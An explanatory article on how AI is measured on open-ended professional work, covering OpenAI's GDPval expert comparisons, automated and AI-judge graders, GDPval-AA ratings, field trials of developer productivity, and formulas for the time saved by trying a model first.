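# Expert-graded evaluations and field trials of AI on open-ended professional work

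## Measuring work that no automatic test can score

Expert-graded evaluations and field trials measure how well artificial intelligence (AI) does professional work when no computer program can check the result. When a program can check the result, as with a mathematics problem that has a known answer, measurement takes little effort and comes out the same every time. Much professional work is open-ended and can't be checked this way. A legal memo, a slide deck, a nursing care plan or a change to a large codebase can succeed in several ways and fail in many more, too many to list beforehand. The finished product of a task, such as a report, a spreadsheet or a piece of code, is called its deliverable.

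In an expert-graded evaluation, people who practise an occupation judge what an AI has produced. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI had professionals compare AI deliverables with human ones. In a field trial, people do their real work in its usual setting, some of it with AI and some without, and researchers measure the difference. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran such a trial with software developers for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*.

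### What a unit test settles and a memo leaves open

An automatic test is a program that decides without human judgement whether an output is correct. Suppose a programmer must write a function that turns a date into a calendar quarter. Her colleagues supply unit tests, short programs that run the function on known inputs and compare its outputs with the right answers. For example, 14 February should give the first quarter and 1 October the fourth. The function passes only if every output matches. Nobody has to read the code to find out whether it passed, and checking ten thousand attempts takes little more effort than checking one.

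Suppose a lawyer must write a memo advising a client whether to sign a commercial lease. The memo has to get the law right, make sense to the client, highlight the biggest risk, and be short enough for a busy person to finish. These goals conflict, because each added qualification makes the memo more accurate but harder to use. A program could count the words and confirm that the cited statutes exist, but a memo that passed both checks could still give bad advice.

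The request also leaves out many facts that would change the advice. For example, the client may have fought the same landlord in court or may plan to sell the business next spring. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) gives the example of a lawyer who has to talk to the client before deciding whether a legal brief is the right document.

Economists and legal scholars call an agreement with gaps like these an incomplete contract, meaning one that does not specify the intended behaviour in every contingency. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies the idea to AI. Human contracts work despite their gaps because law and culture supply implied terms, so a carpenter knows not to knock over the vase even if the contract doesn't mention it. The designer of an AI system's objective also leaves gaps, but cannot count on the system to fill them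 in the same way. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models. A complete contract would need a correct reward for every possible pair of input and output, which nobody can write down.

Competent judges also disagree. One partner in the law firm wants the recommendation in the first line, while another thinks a client who reads only that line will get into trouble. More facts about the lease would not settle the disagreement. Judgments of quality are also a matter of degree. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) makes this point about searches of specialist documents, where only someone who knows the subject can tell how good a reworded query is.

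### Grading the deliverable

A quarterly sales analysis has all these features on a small scale. An analyst at a wholesale firm receives an export of the quarter's orders, last quarter's workbook and a request from the sales director to explain what changed and what to do about it. She delivers a spreadsheet and a four-page report. An AI model given the same files and request can also produce a report.

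To compare the two reports, an evaluator can label them A and B and give them to an experienced analyst from another firm without saying who or what wrote each. The analyst reads the request and the files, then ranks the reports. This is a blinded pairwise comparison. Blinding matters because a grader who knows that a machine wrote a report may score it lower or higher for that reason alone. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations for trials, advises evaluators to remove identifying metadata, shuffle the order of the outputs and choose graders who have no other role in the study.

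The win rate is the share of comparisons in which graders prefer the AI deliverable to the human one. If graders make 100 comparisons and prefer the AI's sales report 40 times, call a tie 10 times and prefer the analyst's report 50 times, the win rate is 40%, or 50% if ties count as successes for the AI. Evaluations should state how they count ties, because 50% could be read as parity even though graders preferred the analyst's report more often than the AI's.

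Some evaluators use a rubric, a list of written criteria, often with points. A rubric for the sales report might give three points if the totals match the ledger, two if the report breaks sales down by region, three if it identifies the cause of the largest fall and two if it stays within four pages. Graders who use a rubric are more consistent, and the author of a weak report can see where it lost points. But somebody has to think of the criteria beforehand, so a rubric can miss faults that nobody anticipated. For example, a report that will be sent to a loyal customer could blame that customer by name and still score ten out of ten.

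How far to trust any of these verdicts depends partly on inter-rater agreement, which is how often two graders give the same verdict on the same comparison. If two analysts each judge 100 pairs of sales reports and pick the same report 80 times, their agreement is 80%. That sounds better than it is, because two people tossing coins would agree about 50 times. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance, divides the 30 points above chance by the 50 points that were available and gives 0.6. Ties need a further rule. Patwardhan and colleagues score a preference for the AI deliverable as 1, a preference for the human one as 0 and a tie as 0.5, and for two graders' scores H₁ and H₂ they define agreement as the average of

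1 − |H₁ − H₂|.

A tie from one grader and a win from the other count as half an agreement. Under this rule, graders who chose among the three verdicts at random would reach about 56% agreement.

Low agreement may mean that graders are careless or have understood the instructions differently, which practice on shared examples can fix. It may also mean that good analysts want different things from a sales report, in which case training graders to agree only teaches them to share one taste. Either way, a single verdict is weak evidence, and an average over many graders and tasks is much stronger.

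Because experts' time is scarce, evaluators also build automated graders, which are AI models that judge deliverables in place of experts. An automated grader could read a thousand pairs of sales reports overnight and predict which report in each pair the outside analyst would prefer. Evaluators can check these predictions by having experts judge a sample of the same pairs and counting how often the two match. A grader that matches experts on ordinary reports may not match them on unusual reports, or on reports from a newer model whose mistakes are harder to spot.

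### Trials with people at work

A grader sees only the finished report, so she cannot tell how long somebody spent checking it or whether the analyst could have done better by ignoring the AI. Measuring either requires a trial with human participants.

In a randomized trial, chance decides which tasks or people get AI, so the groups differ only by luck and by access to AI. The wholesale firm could toss a coin before each sales report and let the analyst use AI only if it lands heads. After enough reports, the difference in average hours between the two groups of reports estimates how access to AI changes her working time. The percentage change in that time is called a speed-up if the time falls and a slowdown if it rises.

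Trials usually measure the effect of having access to AI rather than the effect of using it. Suppose half the analysts with permission to use AI never open it, while the other half save two hours a report. Access then saves one hour on average, which is the right figure for a director deciding whether to buy licences for everyone. An analyst who knows she will use the tool cares more about the two hours. Researchers can calculate that figure by dividing the average saving by the share of people who used AI, provided that permission alone had no effect on those who didn't use it and that nobody in the comparison group used AI.

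The unit of randomization is whatever is randomly assigned to be done with or without AI: a single report, an analyst's work or a whole firm's. Becker and colleagues randomized by task, after the developers had listed the tasks they meant to do. Randomizing by report lets each analyst serve as her own comparison, which removes the effect of differences in skill between analysts. But a template that she builds with AI in the spring may speed up the report she writes without it in the summer. Randomizing by analyst prevents this, but templates built with AI can still reach analysts working without it, since colleagues share them. Randomizing by firm prevents both problems but gives a less precise estimate, because 200 analysts in ten firms provide only ten random assignments.

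Because chance still affects the result, researchers report a confidence interval, a range of values for the true effect that fit the data. If they repeated the trial many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true value. Suppose the sales-report trial finds a speed-up of 15%, with an interval from a 5% slowdown to a 35% speed-up. AI may be saving the analyst about a third of her time or slowing her down slightly, which the 15% figure alone doesn't show. Win rates need intervals too. A win rate of 40% from 100 independent comparisons has a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 50%.

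A coin toss also guards against one kind of selection effect, a bias that arises because the people or tasks in a study differ systematically from those left out. If the firm compared analysts who had taken up AI with analysts who had not, the first group might finish sooner because quick workers like new tools. Randomization removes that problem, but it doesn't control who joins the trial. An analyst who can no longer imagine working without AI may refuse to take part if they could be assigned to do so, and the trial then misses someone who might have gained a lot. Becker and colleagues list this among the potential biases of their study.

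### Two questions about one sales analysis

The questions "Is the AI's deliverable as good?" and "Is the analyst better off with the AI?" can have different answers, as the sales analysis shows.

Suppose an analyst needs six hours to write the report alone. The AI produces one in a few minutes, and outside graders prefer it slightly more often than hers. When she works with the AI, she spends 15 minutes preparing the request and two hours tracing figures back to the ledger, because she has to sign the report and cannot tell by looking which numbers are wrong. She finds that the AI has described a collapse in northern sales, when the firm had actually moved its largest northern customer to the national accounts team in May. Everybody in the office knows about the move, but no file records it, so the AI made the error and the outside graders missed it. Rewriting the section and the recommendations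 that depend on it takes her another four and a half hours. The total is six hours and 45 minutes, which is longer than she would have needed alone.

The answers can also differ in the other direction, with the AI helping the analyst even though its own report is worse than hers. Suppose the AI's recommendations are so generic that its report loses nearly every comparison. The analyst has it clean the order data and draw the charts, which used to take her two of the six hours and now takes half an hour, including checks. She writes the rest herself and finishes in four and a half hours, with a report as good as before.

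In both cases the analyst cares about what a person and an AI achieve together, counting the person's time, review and corrections. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, argue that AI research has concentrated on whether a system can do a task instead of a human and neglected how much more a human can achieve with its help. Besides time and quality, they propose measuring what the person learns, whether she relies on the AI to the right degree and how easily the two recover from a misunderstanding. An analyst might save an hour but then be unable to answer the director's questions about her own charts, a loss that measuring time alone would miss. *UpBench* (2025) cites an earlier proposal by Haupt and Brynjolfsson for "centaur evaluations", in which humans and AI systems solve tasks jointly.

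Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that trials with people are slow and expensive, and they would use them mainly for systems close to deployment, with cheap tests of the AI alone for early screening. Grading the deliverable is also the right method for some decisions. If the sales director plans to drop the analyst and send out the AI's report unedited, he mostly needs to know how good that report is, which a trial of analysts using AI would not measure. A slowdown in a trial also doesn't prove that the AI's work is poor, because the analyst may have checked it more than she needed to or used the tool badly.

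### How a score becomes a training signal

Developers can also use scores to train their next models. A training signal is the information, usually a numerical reward, that determines which outputs training makes more likely. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several outputs for the same request, something scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Suppose a model writes four versions of the sales report and they score 9, 6, 6 and 3. A common procedure compares each score with the average, which is 6, so it makes the first version more likely, the last less likely, and leaves the middle two roughly unchanged. If all four had scored the same, the scores would not have changed the model. The scorer can be a set of unit tests or, as *RubricHub* (2026) describes, a second model trained on human comparisons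 of responses. It can also be an AI judge that assesses each criterion of a rubric and combines the results into one number. Training then depends strongly on the quality of the judge, according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026).

The algorithm receives information about a report's quality only through the score, so training can reinforce errors in the score. Random errors do the least damage because they largely cancel over thousands of reports, while consistent errors push the model in the same direction each time. If the judge gives an extra point for every chart, reports with more charts become more likely, whether or not anyone needs them. If the judge cannot detect a wrong explanation of the northern sales figures, a confident wrong explanation scores as high as a correct one. A score can also accurately measure the wrong thing. A reward based only on which report graders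 prefer does not account for the two hours the analyst spends tracing figures, so training on it will reduce that time only by chance.

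## GDPval: experts compare AI deliverables with human ones

GDPval uses blinded pairwise comparison to evaluate work from 44 occupations, including law, nursing, accounting and property management. OpenAI released it in September 2025 and named it after gross domestic product (GDP) because its tasks come from the sectors that contribute most to the US total. Patwardhan and colleagues later revised their paper for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and changed some of their descriptions of the results.

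### From sectors to tasks

Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024. The largest was real estate at 13.8%, and the smallest was information, which includes film and journalism, at 5.4%. Within each sector they picked the five mainly digital occupations with the highest total pay. Retail trade supplied only four, so there are 44 occupations in all. People in these occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

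To decide which occupations were mainly digital, the researchers used O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of the tasks in each job. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labelled each task as digital or manual. The researchers gave more weight to tasks that are frequent, important and relevant, and an occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the weighted total. Software developers and lawyers scored 100%. Counter and rental clerks scored 64%, partly because GPT-4o counted answering the telephone and explaining rental fees as digital work.

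OpenAI then recruited people with at least four years' experience in these jobs. They had 14 years on average. Applicants also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz, and OpenAI accepted about one in ten. Each expert wrote requests based on their own working life, attached any files the work required and supplied a deliverable. OpenAI says some deliverables were real work and others were close imitations.

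An AI model checked each task for obvious faults, such as missing files or work that would take only five minutes. A general reviewer checked that the task met the project's rules. Someone from the task's occupation then judged whether it was typical of the job and whether a colleague could complete it with the files supplied, and another expert sent it back for changes until it was good enough. Each task received at least three human reviews, and five on average.

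The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. OpenAI published the requests and reference files for 220 of them, five per occupation. It calls these the gold subset, and the published win rates come from them. The experts estimate that half of these 220 tasks take a professional five hours or less and that the longest takes 100 hours.

The gold subset covers 26 of O*NET's 41 general work activities but only 208 of the 1,470 specific tasks that the researchers counted, or about 14%. It has five tasks per occupation, so a win rate for lawyers or nurses depends heavily on which five it includes.

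### A concierge's operating procedure

Patwardhan and colleagues' conference poster shows one of the public tasks, which comes from a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii. The club offers a secondary membership that lets new or prospective members stay on the property while they buy or build a home there. The concierge wants a standard operating procedure that tells the team how to book these stays. It has to include every step and system involved, show screenshots, look professionally branded and work in print and on screen.

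The request comes with two Word documents, one listing the steps for making a reservation and the other containing the screenshots. An AI model receives the request and both documents and must return a finished PDF. Experts then compare it with the PDF that the concierge made.

Only someone who has worked as a concierge can judge whether a new employee could follow the instructions while a guest waits at the desk. But the concierge has already decided that the team needs a written procedure, listed the correct steps and taken the screenshots. The AI mainly has to combine the two documents accurately and lay out the result well.

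Other tasks require more working out, such as one in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, a page from a company that tests AI models. A sound technician for a touring band needs a one-page drawing of the stage that shows every microphone, amplifier and monitor speaker. The drummer wants a speaker at about the ten o'clock position that carries both singers' voices. The singers use earpieces but also want speakers in front of them. The drawing needs numbered lists of inputs and outputs, with the speakers in counterclockwise order from one side of the stage. A mistake in the numbering could send the wrong sound to a musician.

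### An hour or more for each comparison

The graders also came from the relevant occupation. Each read the request and the reference files, then ranked unlabelled deliverables from the expert and from AI models. Graders could rate an AI deliverable as better than, as good as, or worse than the human one, and they wrote down their reasons. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

Patwardhan and colleagues had each model attempt each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt. This gives nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 per model over the 220 tasks. Each comparison takes an hour or more, so grading one model takes about a year of one person's working time.

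Those 1,980 comparisons provide less information than 1,980 independent ones would. All nine comparisons for a task involve the same request and the same human deliverable, so a task that suits a model badly can produce nine losses. The 95% confidence interval for a win rate near 50% would extend about two percentage points either way if every comparison were independent, but nearly seven if the nine comparisons for each task always had the same result.

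The blinding was also imperfect, as the researchers acknowledge. They removed model names from filenames but did not change the style or content of the deliverables. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Anthropic's Claude frequently wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. A grader who recognised these habits would know that an AI had made the deliverable. The researchers could have measured how often this happened by asking graders to guess who or what made each one.

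The human deliverable also had an advantage because it came from the person who wrote the request and knew exactly what they wanted, while the AI had only the written request. Another professional working from the same request might also lose to the task's author more than half the time. If so, an AI could score below 50% and still match a typical professional. The rounds of review probably reduced this advantage by making the requests clearer, but they can't have removed it altogether.

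### The results in 2025

The researchers tested four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, o4-mini, o3 and GPT-5), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. Claude Opus 4.1 did best. Graders rated 47.6% of its deliverables as good as or better than the human one. The preprint described this as just over half the tasks, which the ICLR version corrected to just under half.

OpenAI's models had improved quickly, from a win rate of 12.5% for GPT-4o (spring 2024) to 39.0% for GPT-5 (summer 2025). It is unclear whether these figures count ties. Patwardhan and colleagues define them as the share of comparisons in which graders rated the AI deliverable better, but The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* lists GPT-5 at 38.8% and labels that figure "wins or ties".

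Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, and had the highest win rates on PDFs, spreadsheets and presentations. GPT-5 did best on plain text. In their preprint, Patwardhan and colleagues credited GPT-5 with accuracy, including correct calculations. In the ICLR version, they instead credited it with following instructions, such as using the requested format and including every section. Some of the difference between the models may come from the tasks, because plain text and slides tend to come from different occupations.

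To find out why models lost, the researchers had an AI model sort the graders' written reasons into categories. Adding up their finer categories gives these shares of all the deliverables sampled from each model:

| Reason | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | 2.7% | 2.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Missing files, content or visuals, or the wrong format | 8.5% | 10.0% | 23.4% | 22.6% |
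| Broken formatting or unusable files | 3.5% | 5.9% | 6.0% | 9.0% |

Failure to follow instructions was the most common reason for all four models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 frequently promised files they didn't provide, or ignored the data they were given. The ICLR version's praise for GPT-5 doesn't quite match the figures, in which Opus 4.1 failed to follow instructions slightly less often.

The low rates of factual error may understate how often the deliverables contained errors. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, but the three categories cover only about 18% of its deliverables, so most of its losses have no specific label. Graders were also explaining a preference rather than listing every mistake. A grader who rejects a report because half its charts are missing has little reason to check the numbers.

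Win rates were highest on tasks that take an expert less than two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. The strongest models came close to 50% in government, retail and wholesale, while in some other sectors every model had a low win rate. The overall average is therefore a poor guide to what a model can do for a particular company's staff.

An AI deliverable can lose a comparison because it is slightly weaker or because it is dangerous, so Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate the deliverables with which GPT-5 had lost. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were catastrophic, which covered failures such as a wrong diagnosis, an insult to a customer or a recommendation to commit fraud. In another 23% of ratings, the second expert preferred GPT-5's version. In the rest, just under half, the expert judged the deliverable acceptable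 but weaker than the human one.

GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so catastrophic failures make up nearly 2% of everything it produced. That rate might be acceptable for a marketing team's slide decks, but not for a hospital's care plans. A win rate doesn't show how serious the failures are, because a dull paragraph and a wrong diagnosis each count as one loss. The experts rated the severity of only GPT-5's failures, so there is no comparable figure for how often the professionals made catastrophic mistakes on the same tasks.

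### Shorter requests and cleaner files

The researchers also tested how much GPT-5's score depended on its instructions. In one experiment, they cut the requests to an average of 42% of their original length. The short versions left out details such as where to find data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. The short request for the golf club's procedure, for example, might omit which document holds the steps and which holds the screenshots.

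GPT-5 did worse with the short requests, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The experiment used an earlier version of the gold subset, so its win rates are not comparable with the main results. No professionals worked from the short versions, so the experiment also doesn't show that AI copes with vague requests worse than people do. Unlike GPT-5, though, a professional could have asked what a vague request meant.

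In another experiment, the researchers tried to fix GPT-5's formatting. More than half of the PDFs it generated contained black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had egregious formatting errors. They wrote a general prompt that told GPT-5 to convert its files into images, check every page and correct any errors. The prompt also told it to avoid unusual characters and unnecessary words. With this prompt, GPT-5 inspected its deliverables this way 97% of the time, up from 15%. The black squares disappeared, the rate of egregious errors in PowerPoint files fell to 64%, and the win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

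The prompt may not account for the whole gain, because the researchers also let GPT-5 fetch material from the web and had it produce four versions of each deliverable, from which another run of GPT-5 chose the best. Still, the gain is close to the most that GPT-5 gained from more reasoning effort, 6.1 points. Reasoning effort is a setting that lets a model work longer before it answers.

Better formatting is a real improvement, since clients don't want black squares in their reports. But the prompt added nothing to GPT-5's knowledge of accounting or nursing. A five-point rise in a new model's win rate could therefore come from better professional knowledge or only from checking its slides for formatting errors.

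### An automated grader for the same comparisons

Grading each model takes a year of expert time, which is too much for routine testing, so the researchers built an automated grader based on GPT-5. It receives the request, the reference files, two deliverables and a rubric, and picks the better deliverable. Experts trained in rubric writing drafted the rubrics, and another expert from the occupation reviewed them. An AI model then suggested improvements, which an expert checked.

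The documentation for EvalScope, a software package for testing AI models, includes one of these GDPval rubrics. In the task, an auditor has to check a company's figures on financial crime risk and choose a sample of them for testing. The rubric gives two points if the file is an Excel workbook named "Sample", two if it contains a worksheet named "Sample Size Calculation", and one if the first worksheet has the right name. It also gives five points for overall formatting and style. A program could check the names, but the points for formatting and style depend on the grader's taste.

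Patwardhan and colleagues measure agreement between the automated grader and an expert the same way they measure it between two experts, replacing the second expert's score with the grader's. They then average the results over all of a model's deliverables. Agreement was 65.7% between the automated grader and an expert, compared with 70.8% between two experts.

Random verdicts would produce agreement of about 56%, or 50% if nobody ever called a tie. The experts beat chance by 15 to 21 points and the automated grader by 10 to 16, so the five-point gap between them is a quarter to a third of the experts' advantage over chance. The researchers considered Cohen's kappa less suitable for their data because the three verdicts have an order. However, weighted kappa can take order into account and would have given a figure already corrected for chance.

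Agreement also depends on which models are tested, and it was highest for the weaker ones, whose work is easier to tell apart from a professional's. Against GPT-4o, a grader that always chose the human deliverable would match the experts most of the time. The automated grader is therefore least dependable when two deliverables are close in quality, which happens more often as models improve.

The automated grader agreed less with experts on work from OpenAI's stronger models. The researchers link this to earlier evidence that AI models tend to favour their own output. They excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader has no internet access, can run code only in Python and has trouble with sound. Grading errors matter more if a developer uses the grades as training rewards.

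OpenAI offered the grader to outsiders as an experimental service but still recommended comparison by experts. The service had stopped accepting grading requests by November 2026, according to EvalScope's documentation. The documentation describes verdicts from other AI judges as rough estimates, not official GDPval scores.

### Later scores from human graders

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reported that expert human judges rated GPT-5.2 Thinking's deliverables as good as or better than the human ones in 70.9% of comparisons. OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as its first model to perform at or above a human expert level on GDPval. At ICLR 2026, Patwardhan and colleagues presented updated results in which several models won or tied more than 50% of comparisons and the best won or tied about 74%.

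At these levels, how ties are counted probably doesn't change who is ahead. GPT-5.2 lost 29.1% of its comparisons, so graders preferred its deliverables more often than the human ones unless ties made up more than 41.8% of all comparisons.

Scores rose about 32 points in roughly four months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, compared with 26 points in more than a year from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Some of the later gain may have come from work aimed at tasks of this kind. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that further training had improved an experimental version of GPT-5 on GDPval. The gold subset has also been public since then, so its requests may have entered the training data of newer models, deliberately or by accident. Testing models on GDPval's 1,100 unpublished tasks would help check for this, because a model that had merely learned the public tasks should do worse on the unpublished ones.

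### GDPval-AA, where AI models are the judges

Many of the GDPval scores that circulated in 2026 came from GDPval-AA, a variant that Artificial Analysis runs. It uses the 220 public tasks and gives each model a web browser and a command line for running programs. The graders are also AI models, and they compare one AI model's deliverable with another's, so a GDPval-AA score is not a win rate against professionals.

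The scores are Elo ratings, a system that chess players use. Each model has a rating, and the gap between two ratings predicts how often one model will beat the other. On the usual scale, the expected score of model A against model B, with a tie counting as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A model with a lead of 100 points should score about 64%, and one with a lead of 400 points about 91%. Only the gaps matter in this formula. Adding 500 to every rating would change none of the predictions, so the evaluator has to choose a fixed point for the scale.

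Artificial Analysis has changed both the judges and the fixed point of its rating scale. In the first version, Gemini 3 Pro was the only judge, and GPT-5.2 led with a rating of 1428, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 1399, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Mikhail Doroshenko reported in his newsletter that Claude Opus 4.7 had a rating of about 1753 by April 2026. On 15 June, according to the systems-analysis.ru wiki article *GDPval-AA v2*, Artificial Analysis replaced the single judge with a rotating panel of three AI models and reset the scale so that the human experts' deliverables were rated roughly 1000.

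The scale changed again in version 2.1, for which Artificial Analysis set the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first with 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 1856. Each rating has a margin of about 26 points either way, so the order of the three could easily be due to chance. Opus 5.5's 1866 can't be compared with Opus 4.7's 1753 from April, because the two ratings are on different scales.

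On the June scale, a rating above 1000 meant that AI judges tended to rate the model's deliverables above the experts', though experts might not have agreed. Using a panel of three judges reduces the effect of one model's bias toward its own style, but not of a bias that all three share. If all three reward long, confident reports, for example, models that write such reports will rise in the ranking whether or not a professional would want to use them. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with experts less often than experts agreed with each other, even when every pair included a human deliverable, and two strong AI deliverables may be harder to rank.

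GDPval-AA is still useful for comparing new models cheaply and under the same conditions, which OpenAI's announcements don't offer. But by November 2026, Artificial Analysis had dropped it from its Intelligence Index, a combined score from several tests, and gave most of the index's weight for knowledge work to tasks from simulated projects that last several weeks.

### How much "parity with experts" covers

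In 2025, Patwardhan and colleagues described models as beginning to approach parity with industry experts. In later human grading of the same tasks, experts now tend to prefer the best AI deliverables to those of experienced professionals. The professionals set a high standard, since they had 14 years' experience on average and had written the requests themselves. This evidence is directly relevant to a company that already receives clear, complete requests and needs documents in return.

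The evidence is weaker for work that develops over several drafts, because GDPval is one-shot. A model receives one request, submits one deliverable and gets no feedback. OpenAI gives the examples of revising a legal brief after the client has read it and revisiting a data analysis because a number looks odd. A model that writes an excellent first draft may still handle the client's objections badly or miss the odd number.

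GDPval's tasks are also precisely specified. The expert graders rated 89% of the requests in the gold subset as well specified, meaning that they were as clear and detailed as a professional would expect at work, and only about 3% as overspecified. But Patwardhan and colleagues warn that in real life it often takes effort to find out the full context and decide what to work on. Both can be true, because a request can look normal to the analyst who receives it after her manager has spent a week deciding what to ask for. GDPval does not test that earlier work.

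GDPval's review process admitted a task only if another member of the occupation could complete it with the context provided. Because of this selection effect, work that depends on knowing the office, the client or past disagreements had little chance of being included, however common it is.

Finally, the tasks are self-contained. Patwardhan and colleagues left out work that requires extensive tacit knowledge, personally identifiable information, proprietary software or communication between people. In some occupations this excludes much of the job. GPT-4o's labels rated registered nurses' work 81% digital, but GDPval excludes nurses' conversations with patients and their use of real patient records. It also excludes the telephone calls that helped rental clerks qualify as digital workers. Winning most comparisons on five nursing documents therefore shows only that a model matches nurses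 at writing those documents.

Even for the documents, parity is an average over many deliverables. A manager who receives a single deliverable from an AI has no expert version to compare it with and doesn't know whether it is one of the bad ones. Checking takes time, which a win rate doesn't measure. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that time separately.

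## What GDPval's win rates imply about time saved

Patwardhan and colleagues estimate how much time professionals would save by giving GDPval's tasks to an AI model first. They combined the win rates, which come from experts comparing AI deliverables with human ones, with average times for doing a task and for checking a deliverable. They didn't time anyone working this way. If checking takes no time and every draft is usable, GPT-5 is 90 times as fast as the experts. When the researchers included review and rework, the speedup fell to 1.12 times.

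### One try, then the work by hand

The calculation uses four quantities. H is the time an expert needs to do the task alone, which averages 404 minutes over the 220 public tasks. R is the time a person needs to review the AI's draft. It averages 109 minutes, based on software that recorded how long graders spent on a task the first time they saw it. M is the time the model needs, about 4.5 minutes for GPT-5 (404 divided by 90). The last quantity, w, is the win rate, 0.39 for GPT-5, which the calculation treats as the chance that the draft is good enough to use.

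Every task takes M + R, because the person has to wait for the draft and read it however good it is. If the draft is good enough, the work ends there. Otherwise, with probability 1 − w, the person does the whole task alone, which takes another H. The average time is therefore

M + R + (1 − w)H.

For GPT-5 this gives 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. That is 44 minutes (11%) less than working alone, and 404/360 gives the ratio of 1.12. A faster model would barely change the result, because the model's response takes only 4.5 of the 360 minutes.

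The same formula applies to cost. At median wages, doing a task costs $361 and reviewing a draft costs $86, while using GPT-5 costs less than a dollar. Trying GPT-5 first lowers the average cost per task to about $307.

The table gives the researchers' ratios for four OpenAI models and the average minutes the formula implies for one try. A ratio below 1 means that using the model takes longer than working alone.

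| Model | Win rate | Ratio without review | Minutes with one try | Ratio with one try | Ratio with unlimited tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 464 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 398 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 373 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 360 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

The 39.0% for GPT-5 almost certainly counts ties, since OpenAI later reported 38.8% for wins and ties together and 35.5% for clear wins alone. Counting ties makes sense here because a draft as good as the expert's doesn't need redoing. If only clear wins counted, the ratio would be 1.08.

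### The break-even win rate

Trying the model first saves time if M + R + (1 − w)H is less than H, which simplifies to

w > (M + R)/H.

For GPT-5, the threshold on the right-hand side is 113.5/404, or about 28%. GPT-4o's win rate was well below that. Each try with GPT-4o took about 110 minutes, nearly all of it review, and saved 404 minutes in only one case out of eight, or about 50 minutes on average. The person therefore lost about an hour per task, even though GPT-4o wrote its drafts more than three times as fast as GPT-5. o4-mini's win rate was just above the threshold, and it saved about six minutes per task.

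The threshold depends mostly on how long it takes to check the work compared with doing it. Suppose an accountant needs two hours to write a report and GPT-5 drafts it in 4.5 minutes. If she can check the draft in half an hour, the threshold is a win rate of 29%. If checking takes an hour because she has to trace every figure to its source, the threshold rises to 54%.

### The same sum with a newer model

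OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reported that GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of GDPval comparisons. With GPT-5's times, the formula gives 4.5 + 109 + 0.151 × 404, or about 175 minutes, which is 2.3 times as fast as working alone. This is only an illustration, because the announcement doesn't include GPT-5.5's completion times and the review time comes from graders who read the work of older models.

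Newer models may also be slower. OpenAI said that GPT-5.2 produced GDPval deliverables at more than 11 times the speed of experts, which implies up to 37 minutes per task if experts take 404 minutes. If GPT-5.5 also took 37 minutes, the total would be about 207 minutes and the ratio just under 2. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a different test in which models operate a computer. The formula counts time spent waiting for the model as lost, even though a person can do other work in the meantime.

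Even a model that never lost a comparison would make the person only 3.6 times as fast, because reviewing each draft would take 109 minutes. Review takes up 30% of the total time with GPT-5 and more than 60% in the GPT-5.5 illustration, so faster review would now save more time than a higher win rate.

This calculation is hard to update for later models. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) lists ratings from GDPval-AA, the version with AI judges, and the launch tables for GPT-6 Astra contain no GDPval score. Converting a GDPval-AA rating into a win rate against professionals would be risky. GPT-5.5's rating of about 1494, on a scale that put the experts at roughly 1000, implies a score of about 94% against them, but human graders gave it 84.9%, even with every tie counted as a success.

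### Several tries

A person who rejects a draft can also ask for another one. Suppose they allow up to n tries before doing the work themselves. The second try happens only if the first fails, with probability 1 − w, and the third only if both fail, with probability (1 − w)². Adding these up gives an average time of

(M + R) × (1 − (1 − w)ⁿ)/w + (1 − w)ⁿ × H.

With GPT-5 and three tries, the person reviews about two drafts on average and still has to do 23% of the tasks alone. The total is 317 minutes. As the number of tries, n, grows, the total approaches (M + R)/w, or 291 minutes, which gives the published ratio of 1.39. That ratio therefore assumes the person keeps retrying the model and never does the task alone.

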